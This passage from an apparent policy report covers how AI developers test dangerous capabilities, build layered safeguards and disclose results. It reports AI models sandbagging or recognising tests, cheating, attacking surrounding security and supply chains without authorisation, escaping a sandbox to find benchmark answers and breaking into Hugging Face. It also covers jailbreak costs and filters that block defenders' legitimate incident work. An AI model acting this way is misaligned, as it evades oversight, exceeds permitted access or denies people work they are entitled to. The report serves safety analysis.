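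The result overstates what a member of the public could do with these models, for three reasons. AISI switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse, no security team was monitoring the network and removing intruders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The disabled safeguards matter less if the attacker is the model itself, acting against its developer's wishes, or someone who has stolen its weights.

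The result may understate the models' full ability, though. Because both models solved the range every time, it can't show how much harder a network they could have beaten. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* helps with this, because its tests use real software and hardware and include harder targets. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium ones and 39% of Hard ones, but solved none of the Elite ones. The model might seem able to break into anything if judged only by the Zero Energy result, or harmless if judged only by the Elite result.

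Irregular's difficulty labels are only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges and 17% of the Hard ones.

### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model and others none. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

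The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have done anything from cutting people's chances by about three quarters to multiplying them by 2.6.

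The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest that the models helped modestly. People with models did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis added after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is well below the factor of four that Zhang and colleagues found on screen, although the two studies measured different things.

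The trial could overstate the danger because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. The models also ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. But the trial could also understate the danger, because many participants were poor at getting help from the models. Four in ten of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

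The trial's biggest problem is probably its age. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and gained GPT-5 only in the last few weeks. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' chats and found that novices failed in part because the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Many people assume instead that novices fail because text can't teach hands-on skill, a barrier that better models might not remove. The trial is good evidence about models from mid-2025, but it offers little reassurance about current ones.

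### No success in 100 attempts

Suppose a model tries a dangerous task 100 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. By the usual convention, a value of *p* remains plausible unless it makes the result less than 5% likely. The highest plausible value is therefore the solution of:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

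A true success rate of about 3% is still compatible with 100 failures in 100 attempts. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 3 divided by *n* after *n* attempts without a success. This estimate is slightly too high when *n* is small, so this table uses the exact formula.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
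|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Attackers can try repeatedly, so even at a 3% success rate, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy was $168, and at that price 100 attempts would cost $16,800. A tester would need 3,000 attempts to lower the upper limit on the success rate to 0.1%, which would cost about $500,000 for a single task.

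The same arithmetic applies when every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, still high enough to worry anyone who runs a similar network.

These limits account only for chance. If testers used a poor prompt in all 100 attempts, the true rate with a good prompt could be far above 3%.

### Why "cannot rule out" became enough

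By 2025 leading models were outscoring experts on sets of biology questions, so developers could no longer cite low scores as evidence that a model needed no special safeguards. The high scores did not prove that the models were dangerous, but several companies added safeguards that year because they could not rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help.

Laboratory trials were too slow to settle the question, because Hong and colleagues published theirs six months after the laboratory work ended. Leaving out a necessary filter could also contribute to an epidemic, which is far worse than annoying some legitimate biologists with an unnecessary one.

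The trial's uncertainty is wide enough to change which safeguards a developer would need. In the earlier worked example, ten groups a year each had a 0.1% chance of a successful biological attack, and the developer would accept 0.004 extra successes a year. Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis estimated that models raised completion of the three core tasks by a factor of 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35. If the same factors applied to whole attacks, a factor of 1.32 would add 0.0032 successes a year, which is below the developer's limit, so no safeguards would be needed. A factor of 2.35 would add 0.0135, and the safeguards would have to stop about 70% of assisted attempts.

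A cautious developer plans for the upper figure. OpenAI reasoned similarly about Astra's hacking ability in August 2026, when it tightened controls before determining whether the model was Critical.

"Cannot rule out" is a vague standard. Failed attempts can never rule out a small success rate, so a company could apply the phrase to almost any model, or avoid it by demanding less certainty. The phrase also fits whether the company thinks a danger is 1% or 60% likely. A developer would do better to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then check that its test could detect one that size. A null result from a trial with a 36% chance of detecting doubled odds should not reassure anyone who thinks a doubling would be dangerous.

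### When the model recognises the test

These measurements assume that the model performs as well as it can. In 2026, system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models, often reported that a model showed signs of detecting that it was being tested. Such a model might behave better than usual, or hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model could learn to sandbag if, for example, its training rewarded it for avoiding answers that led to restrictions.

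Sandbagging undermines the rule of three because the attempts are no longer independent. Suppose testers initially think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, which would let it succeed in one attempt out of ten. If the model always tries, 100 failures reduce that chance to less than one in 100,000. But if a model with the ability would hide it throughout the test 10% of the time, the chance that the model has the ability is still about 2.4% after 100 failures, and it stays there after 1,000 or 10,000. To reduce it further, the testers need another kind of evidence.

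Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it had another AI system review that reasoning, and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. The review of the model's reasoning also found many cases of cheating. Cheating can make a score too high, so testers who look only for hidden ability will miss scores that overstate what a model can do.

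Reading a model's reasoning works less well if the model can control what it writes there, as Astra could to some extent. Testers can also train the model further on the task, which may bring out an ability it was withholding, or they can make the test look more like ordinary use. Realistic tests can put people at risk, as AISI found when agents with internet access began to act against real people.

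## How safeguards are built up and tested

When tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, or can't rule it out, the developer has to make that ability hard to misuse. No single safeguard does this reliably, so developers combine several. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, groups them by whether they act on the model's knowledge, its responses, the traffic to and from it, or users' access to it. All of them depend on the developer keeping the model itself secure.

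### What the model learns

The earliest safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. This mainly addresses misuse, and it still offers some protection if someone steals the model. It also removes useful knowledge, because text about pathogens also helps vaccine researchers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the safeguard can fail if the model pieces the missing knowledge together from harmless material, or if a user supplies it through a prompt or further training.

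The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own test of how well its models exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the uncut version's improvement over K3.

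Hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to keep. The model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. In November, it solved 12 of 100 web-hacking tasks on BB Arena, an outside benchmark, against 22 for the leading model. BB Arena did not test the unfiltered version, so its result doesn't show how much the filtering reduced the model's hacking ability.

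### What the model refuses

Developers next train the model to decline dangerous requests, using examples of good answers and rewards for giving them. The same training can discourage harmful actions that nobody asked for. This training needs no separate system once the model is in use, but it can make the model refuse harmless requests too. A model that refused everything would get the top score on a test that counted only refusals, so Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on harmful and harmless requests of the same type, with more weight on refusing the harmful ones. OpenAI reports that Astra handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones, so improving one does not have to worsen the other.

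Refusal training leaves the dangerous ability in place. The Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the refusal training.

Good behaviour in one test may not carry over to another. OpenAI built simulations that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Four weeks later, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra attacked software supply chains (the outside components that programs rely on) without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's training seems to have fixed the behaviour OpenAI tested for but not a closely related one.

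### Filters on requests and answers

Filters, usually AI systems called classifiers, check users' requests and the model's answers, and block anything that looks dangerous. They catch some misuse that refusal training misses, but fail when a harmful request doesn't resemble the examples they were trained on.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Fable 5 model into four categories. It prohibits uses such as writing ransomware and intends to allow benign ones such as debugging. The other two categories cover tasks that help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic blocks the riskier tasks, including penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), until it can better limit them to trusted users. It would prefer to allow most of the less risky tasks, but still blocks a large fraction of them as a "safety margin", so a request has to look very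 clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

If malicious requests are rare, most of the requests an accurate filter blocks will still be harmless. Suppose 100 requests in a million are malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of harmless requests. It would block 95 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would let about 9,000 more harmless requests through.

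Better design can reduce false alarms. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's filters for that model triggered on 5% of the FrontierBench benchmark, down from 42%, while measures of resistance to attack changed little. OpenAI's filters for GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered on the same benchmark. These rates come from one benchmark, so they don't show how often ordinary customers trigger a filter.

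Filters also use computing power, and checking all of an agent's work, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, takes a lot of it. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that need less computing power because they read the internal activity the model already produces while it answers.

### Who gets access, and what they do with it

A developer can reserve the most dangerous abilities for people it has vetted, as OpenAI did with Astra's advanced cyber features. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a similar system for specialised biology software, with tiers based on each tool's risk and rules for deciding who counts as a legitimate user. Vetting adds paperwork and delay, and a university laboratory will usually find it easier to prove its credentials than an unknown researcher.

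Vetting fails if an approved user is malicious or passes their access to others. The security company ThreatDown reports in *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* that criminal marketplaces already resell access to legitimate frontier models. Restricting a tool also achieves less if outsiders can rebuild it. In October AISI reported on tests of whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information.

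Companies monitor accounts for misuse that a single request may not reveal. OpenAI refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk and considers more context when monitoring them. Monitoring takes away some privacy, and a mistaken flag can interrupt honest work. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra might stop long-running tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A user may also get a dangerous answer before the company closes the account.

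### Security for the model and its tests

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or account checks. OpenAI responded to Astra's hacking ability with stronger encryption and protection for weights, isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. Such controls slow research, and one wrong setting can defeat them. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that Moonshot's earlier model used a configuration flaw to reach the internet from a supposedly sealed test environment and look for a benchmark's answers.

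Test environments need particularly good security because testers often switch off other safeguards to measure a model's full ability. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test for which the company had reduced the models' refusals and removed its usual filters. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

### The arithmetic of layers

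Suppose a developer has three layers, each of which stops 90% of harmful attempts. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets through all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If they all fail on the same attempts, 10% gets through, and the second and third layers add nothing.

Even a small overlap in what safeguards miss can let many more attempts through. Three layers that each stop 90% of attempts let through 0.1% if they fail independently. That rises to about 1.07%, more than ten times as much, if 1% of attempts defeat all three layers at once and the layers otherwise fail independently, with each still stopping 90% overall. Two filters trained on the same examples will probably miss many of the same things, so a developer may gain more from an identity check than from another filter.

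Attackers can also try many times. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, 1,000 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives more realistic starting figures. In November 2026, it put the chance of bypassing safeguards against chemical weapons misuse in one attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The table shows what these rates would mean if attempts were independent.

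| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (three independent layers) | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 13% | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| 5.7% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 44% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

Account bans help by limiting the number of attempts. If a company closes an account after ten suspicious requests, an attacker facing the 0.1% rate has only a 1% chance of success per account and needs 100 accounts to reach a 63% chance. How much a ban helps therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account. Bans help much less with a weaker model, since ten attempts at the 5.7% rate give a 44% chance of at least one success.

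Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn. Once someone finds a general bypass, a method that works on most harmful requests of a given kind, their later attempts succeed far more often, and so do those of anyone else who learns it. The harm then depends mostly on how long the method keeps working. If 50 people a day use it, fixing the flaw within one day limits it to about 50 uses, while fixing it after 30 days allows about 1,500. A quick fix helps much less if the person who found the bypass needs only one answer.

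Some companies repair flaws quickly. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker impersonate a user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. By contrast, *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, found that a publicly available bypass for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked, unchanged, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. FAR.AI got past the newer model's safeguards in 98–100% of attempts in every subject it tested, using methods that low-skilled attackers could use.

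A company can repair only the flaws it knows about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers who find a bypass lack a safe and reliable way to report it. Anthropic now takes reports of cyber bypasses of Fable 5 through a public programme. It has also proposed a five-level severity scale, based on how much a bypass helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar rating system in November. A shared scale could help companies decide which flaws need immediate repair.

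### How hard the safeguards are to defeat

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a general bypass of a model's safeguards. In December 2025 it announced that this time had increased 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the AISI team that attacks safeguards, gives the times as 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one.

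The protection was also uneven. Davies reported that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to break, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed the gains to companies' investment in safeguards, so a company that doesn't invest has little reason to expect its next model to be safer just because it is more capable.

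Results from 2026 don't show whether the best safeguards are still getting stronger. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, a single general bypass worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is close to the seven hours Davies reported in December, but the tests covered different models and possibly different subjects, and AISI's attackers had improved. In February AISI had announced an automated technique for finding general bypasses in the best-defended systems. If software does more of the searching, hours of expert work will be a less useful measure of how strong safeguards are.

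FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a general bypass of a model's safeguards, defined as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The researchers ran the same automated attacks on four leading models, using several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and similar threats.

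| Model, July 2026 | Estimated cost of finding a general bypass |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every subject; $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |

These figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort and has FAR.AI's tools. Someone without the tools might pay more, while an expert could probably do better than these estimates. For some models, expertise increased the number of general bypasses tenfold. FAR.AI also didn't run all its attacks, so the two strongest models passed only the tests it chose to run. A criminal gang could afford $14,000, though that price should deter most people acting on impulse.

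The gap between companies is more informative than the exact prices. FAR.AI found that every weakness was of a known type with existing defences, so the developers with weaker safeguards could have fixed many of them without new research.

### What remains when the weights are public

People who download an open-weight model can run it on their own computers, so the developer can't see what they ask or ban them. Users can leave out the filters, train the model to stop refusing, and keep using an old version after the developer has fixed a flaw. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

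People who want a model modified to remove refusals can download one instead of making it. ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose publishers labelled them as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. Downloads are a poor measure of harm, because one person can download many models and most users may have no criminal purpose.

Removing dangerous training data is more useful here, because the protection is part of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained several models from scratch after filtering out text relevant to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, whereas earlier methods of protecting a finished model had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. The models had 6.9 billion parameters each, and a much larger model, such as Kimi K3 with nearly 3 trillion,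 might recover the missing knowledge more easily.

AISI later found, in October 2026, that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but might not withstand further training. Filtering is probably most useful when the danger lies in specialist knowledge that most users don't need, as with some virology. Moonshot's results suggest that it is much less effective against hacking.

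Open-weight models also limit how long safeguards on closed models can keep an ability out of public reach. AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Good safeguards on a closed model may therefore delay public access to similar hacking skills by only about half a year. That delay helps mainly if software companies use it to find and fix vulnerabilities. The Decoder quotes AISI's warning that the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

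### When safeguards stop the defenders

Open-weight models also help people whom closed models wrongly refuse. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company's security team asked a leading commercial model to analyse records of the attack. ThreatDown reports that the model's safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Such safeguards had not hindered the attack, because OpenAI's models carried it out with their filters off. The team switched to an open-weight model on Hugging Face's own computers, which also kept sensitive data inside the company.

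Mowshowitz partly blames Hugging Face. Anthropic offers exemptions to vetted security workers through its Cyber Verification Program, but as he understood the reports, Hugging Face had relied on the ordinary commercial version of Claude. An exemption is reasonable for a large company that plans ahead, but a small firm may not think of applying until attackers are already in its network and it needs help within hours.

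Anthropic classes log analysis and incident response as benign uses of Fable 5, so blocking them would be an error, and more accurate filters would reduce such errors. But Anthropic deliberately blocks much of the ordinary work of penetration testers, who need a way to prove who they are and that they have permission to do it.

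## What a capability disclosure should contain

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model's tests and safeguards from its developer's documents. In 2019 a group of mostly Google researchers proposed the model card, a page or two on what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Most models at the time did one job, so this was often enough. As models became more general, developers began to publish system cards, which also describe the dangers they tested for and the safeguards around the model.

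A developer can meet its duty to publish a transparency report under California's SB 53 by putting the required information in a system card. A materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk in that card can therefore break the law.

### Three sets of requirements

The table compares SB 53 (as reproduced by AGORA) with the model report in the EU Code of Practice (European Commission, *Safety and Security Chapter*, 2025) and the risk report that Anthropic promises in its own policy.

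| | SB 53 transparency report | Code of Practice model report | Anthropic risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | With each new or substantially modified frontier model | By the time the model goes on the EU market, with later updates | Every three to six months, covering all released models and some internal ones |
| Tests | Large developers only: summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Results; how testers ran and scored each test and drew out the model's ability; at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per test | Evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, for each threat |
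| Decision | No reasons required | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, and what would make that reasoning fail | Remaining risk for each threat and overall, and whether the benefits justify it |
| Outside checks | Large developers only: how far outside evaluators took part | Outside evaluators' reports, where they exist | Results of outside tests where appropriate; separate outside review in some cases |
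| Who sees it | The public, with redactions | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where needed | At least 200 staff, the board and a separate trust see the full report; the public sees a redacted one |

California requires the least disclosure. A frontier developer below the law's revenue threshold has to publish little more than basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Larger developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, but the law sets no minimum level of detail. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the legislature removed requirements to disclose testing when it narrowed the earlier bill.

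The Code requires far more, but most of the detail goes only to the regulator. Anthropic's list is also demanding and covers the company's past decisions as well as its current models, but Anthropic wrote it and can change it.

Under SB 53, a large developer could plausibly summarise months of biological testing by writing that "the model gives no meaningful uplift". A reader couldn't tell from that sentence whether the developer had tested the model well, badly or hardly at all.

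### What a reader needs to know

The most detailed proposal is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard written with advice from 23 experts in government, companies and research. Its 28 criteria for reporting question sets about chemical and biological weapons each have a minimum and a fuller version. Its grades cover only the reporting, so a poor test can get full marks if the developer describes it completely. This is reasonable, because a complete description lets readers see that the test was poor.

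*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. Its examples show how a missing detail can change what a score seems to mean.

OpenAI's report on o3 gave a score of 59% on a virology test, exactly the same as the older o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. When the test's designers used their harder recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden real progress. OpenAI's report did name the format, but did not explain how it could affect the result. (The designers published their recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out.)

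Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The original chart showed that Gemini had improved, but not that it had reached expert level.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but showed none of the questions. Readers could not tell whether they called for simple facts or for plans, and so could not judge what a high score meant. One example question, with the dangerous parts blacked out, would have helped.

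Developers should also report which version of the model they tested and which safeguards were on. A low score with safeguards on may only mean that the model refused to answer. But turning safeguards off does not always reveal the model's full ability. McCaslin and colleagues point to an earlier OpenAI model that scored higher on two tests after safety training than before it, so they recommend testing both versions.

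Readers need similar detail about elicitation, because "we used custom prompts" could describe an afternoon's work or two months' work. STREAM asks for the tools, prompting methods, any further training and the limits on computing power.

The developer should also disclose what result would have changed its decision, and whether it fixed that rule before testing. For example, McCaslin and colleagues describe a developer telling an outside body in advance that it will treat a score below 60% as strong evidence against a dangerous ability. Without such a rule, a company can explain away any score. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to report how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, since some teams have had only days or hours.

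### One claim, rewritten

Suppose Tessel, the imaginary developer from earlier, is about to release its model T2 and has written that T2 "gives no meaningful uplift" for biological weapons. An adequate entry might look like this (all numbers are invented):

| Item | Tessel's entry | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | T2, the same build that customers get, at its highest reasoning effort and with web search | Whether Tessel tested the product it sells |
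| Threat | A novice with a laboratory who tries to make a known virus. Participants made a harmless virus and did not have to buy materials | Whether the task resembles the danger |
| Elicitation | Four hours of training in prompting for each participant; no further training of the model | Whether a determined attacker could get more from it |
| Baselines | 12 of 100 novices succeeded with only the internet, and 13 of 100 with the internet and Tessel's previous model | Whether T2's result is high, and how fast the models are improving |
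| Result and uncertainty | 18 of 100 succeeded with the internet and T2, or 1.5 times the internet-only rate (95% interval 0.76 to 2.95) | Whether the trial could have missed a dangerous effect |
| Safeguards | Off during the trial. With them on, 92 of 100 hired attackers failed to get useful help in a week (95% interval 85% to 96%) | Whether the result reflects ability or refusals, and how well the safeguards work |
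| Known limits and failures | Experts found a serious mistake in 88 of 400 sampled answers (22%). The trial lasted six weeks, and a real attacker could take longer | What might make the next model, or a patient user, more dangerous |
| What would have changed the decision | Set before the trial: add safeguards unless the interval for uplift stays below 2; do not release if residual risk exceeds 0.004 attacks a year | Whether Tessel changed its rule after seeing the results |
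| Residual risk | About 0.003 extra successful attacks a year on cautious assumptions | Whether the risk is within Tessel's limit |
| Who checked | A government institute read the full plan and repeated the analysis, but not the trial | How much depends on Tessel's word |
| What Tessel left out | The laboratory steps, and the methods that beat the safeguards. The institute saw both and agrees with the conclusion | Whether the missing parts could matter |

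Tessel based its original sentence on the difference between 18 and 12 successes, which is not statistically significant. But the same data are compatible with T2 almost tripling a novice's chance of success, so T2 needs safeguards under Tessel's own rule. The full entry therefore gives the opposite impression from the original sentence.

The residual risk uses the invented figures from the earlier biological example, in which ten groups a year each have a 0.1% chance of success without a model. Taking the worse end of both intervals gives:

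10 × 0.001 × (2.95 − 1) × (1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.003

A reader who expects 20 groups a year can double the result to about 0.006, which is above Tessel's limit. Another might doubt that uplift on a harmless virus applies to a whole attack. Both can now identify the assumption they reject and work out how much it matters, which they could not do from the original sentence.

Tessel's lawyers might still prefer the vaguer original because a precise number can turn out to be wrong, but SB 53's good-faith exception should remove most of that worry. Tessel is much safer publishing an honest interval than a confident claim that its data don't support.

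### Limits deserve the same treatment

A capability disclosure should describe how a model fails in ordinary use, because many users will rely on it for legal or medical facts, while most will never try to make a virus. Developers often say little about these failures. *ES-Trace* (2026) cites a study of 32,111 model cards in which limitations and evaluation were among the sections that publishers filled in least often. Those cards came from all kinds of publishers, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier developers also rarely report results on tests of responsible AI, which cover matters such as fairness and privacy.

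One limit that outsiders measure well is a model's tendency to guess. The AA-Omniscience test, one of those listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, asks difficult factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model guessed instead of abstaining:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

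The rate varies widely between leading models. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis put it at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Settings can matter too. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort in October, while Artificial Analysis now lists it at 4% at medium effort. A developer that publishes a rate should therefore include the setting, because customers need to know it.

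Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right, so a wrong answer and an "I don't know" count the same. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 57%, but Artificial Analysis ranked it third on net score, at 20. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so GPT-5.5 must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions it got wrong or declined, was therefore about 86%. A customer who saw only the accuracy figure would have chosen GPT-5.5 without knowing how often it guessed.

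The hallucination rate alone can also mislead. In September the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A model can get a very low rate by declining nearly every question, as the third of these invented models does.

| Invented model, 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
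| Bold | 60 | 32 | 8 | 80% | 35% | 28 |
| Careful | 55 | 5 | 40 | 11% | 8% | 50 |
| Timid | 5 | 1 | 94 | 1% | 17% | 4 |

Bold has the highest accuracy and Timid the lowest hallucination rate, but most people would be better off with Careful, which has the best net score. That score treats a wrong answer as doing as much harm as a right answer does good. For a pharmacist checking a dose, a wrong answer might be ten times as bad. Developers should therefore publish all three counts (right, wrong and declined) so that readers can calculate the measure that suits their use.

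The same approach works for other limits. If an agent fails one long task in five, its developer should also report how often the agent flags these failures, because users can redo a task if they know it failed.

### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a yearly comparison, is the broadest measure of disclosure. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company could make public. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, and the rest cover the model itself and how people use it. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six.

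The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in 2025. That year, IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points from 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

Part of the fall reflects changes in the Index. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy. They also added companies, including xAI and Midjourney, that lowered the average. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

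The Index is also only a rough guide to safety disclosure, because companies can earn many of the points by describing their data and suppliers. IBM's score shows that a company can publish far more than most do, but IBM does not make the models that worry safety researchers most. The Index's findings about testing are more relevant. Companies published plenty of test results, but often too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell how much of a score came from answers the model had seen in training.

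Reed and colleagues examined safety tests more closely in their STREAM comparison. The best-documented test in OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's best-documented test and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's. Seven of the criteria were not met for any test in any report. The missing items included example questions, full details of elicitation and a concrete account of what would have proved the conclusion wrong.

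The reports reviewed predate STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it, and newer reports may be better. The three researchers had helped write the standard they applied, but they sent their findings to the companies and considered any objections before publishing.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a more recent and narrower audit, examines what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about whether people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. It singles out OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first from any developer to report, as part of a normal release, how much a monitor gains from reading that reasoning. The audit used only public documents and recommends that someone with inside access to the companies repeat it.

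These projects measure whether a company's report gives readers enough information to form their own view, not whether the company's conclusions are true. In spring 2025, even the most detailed reports often lacked that information.

### Reasons to hold back

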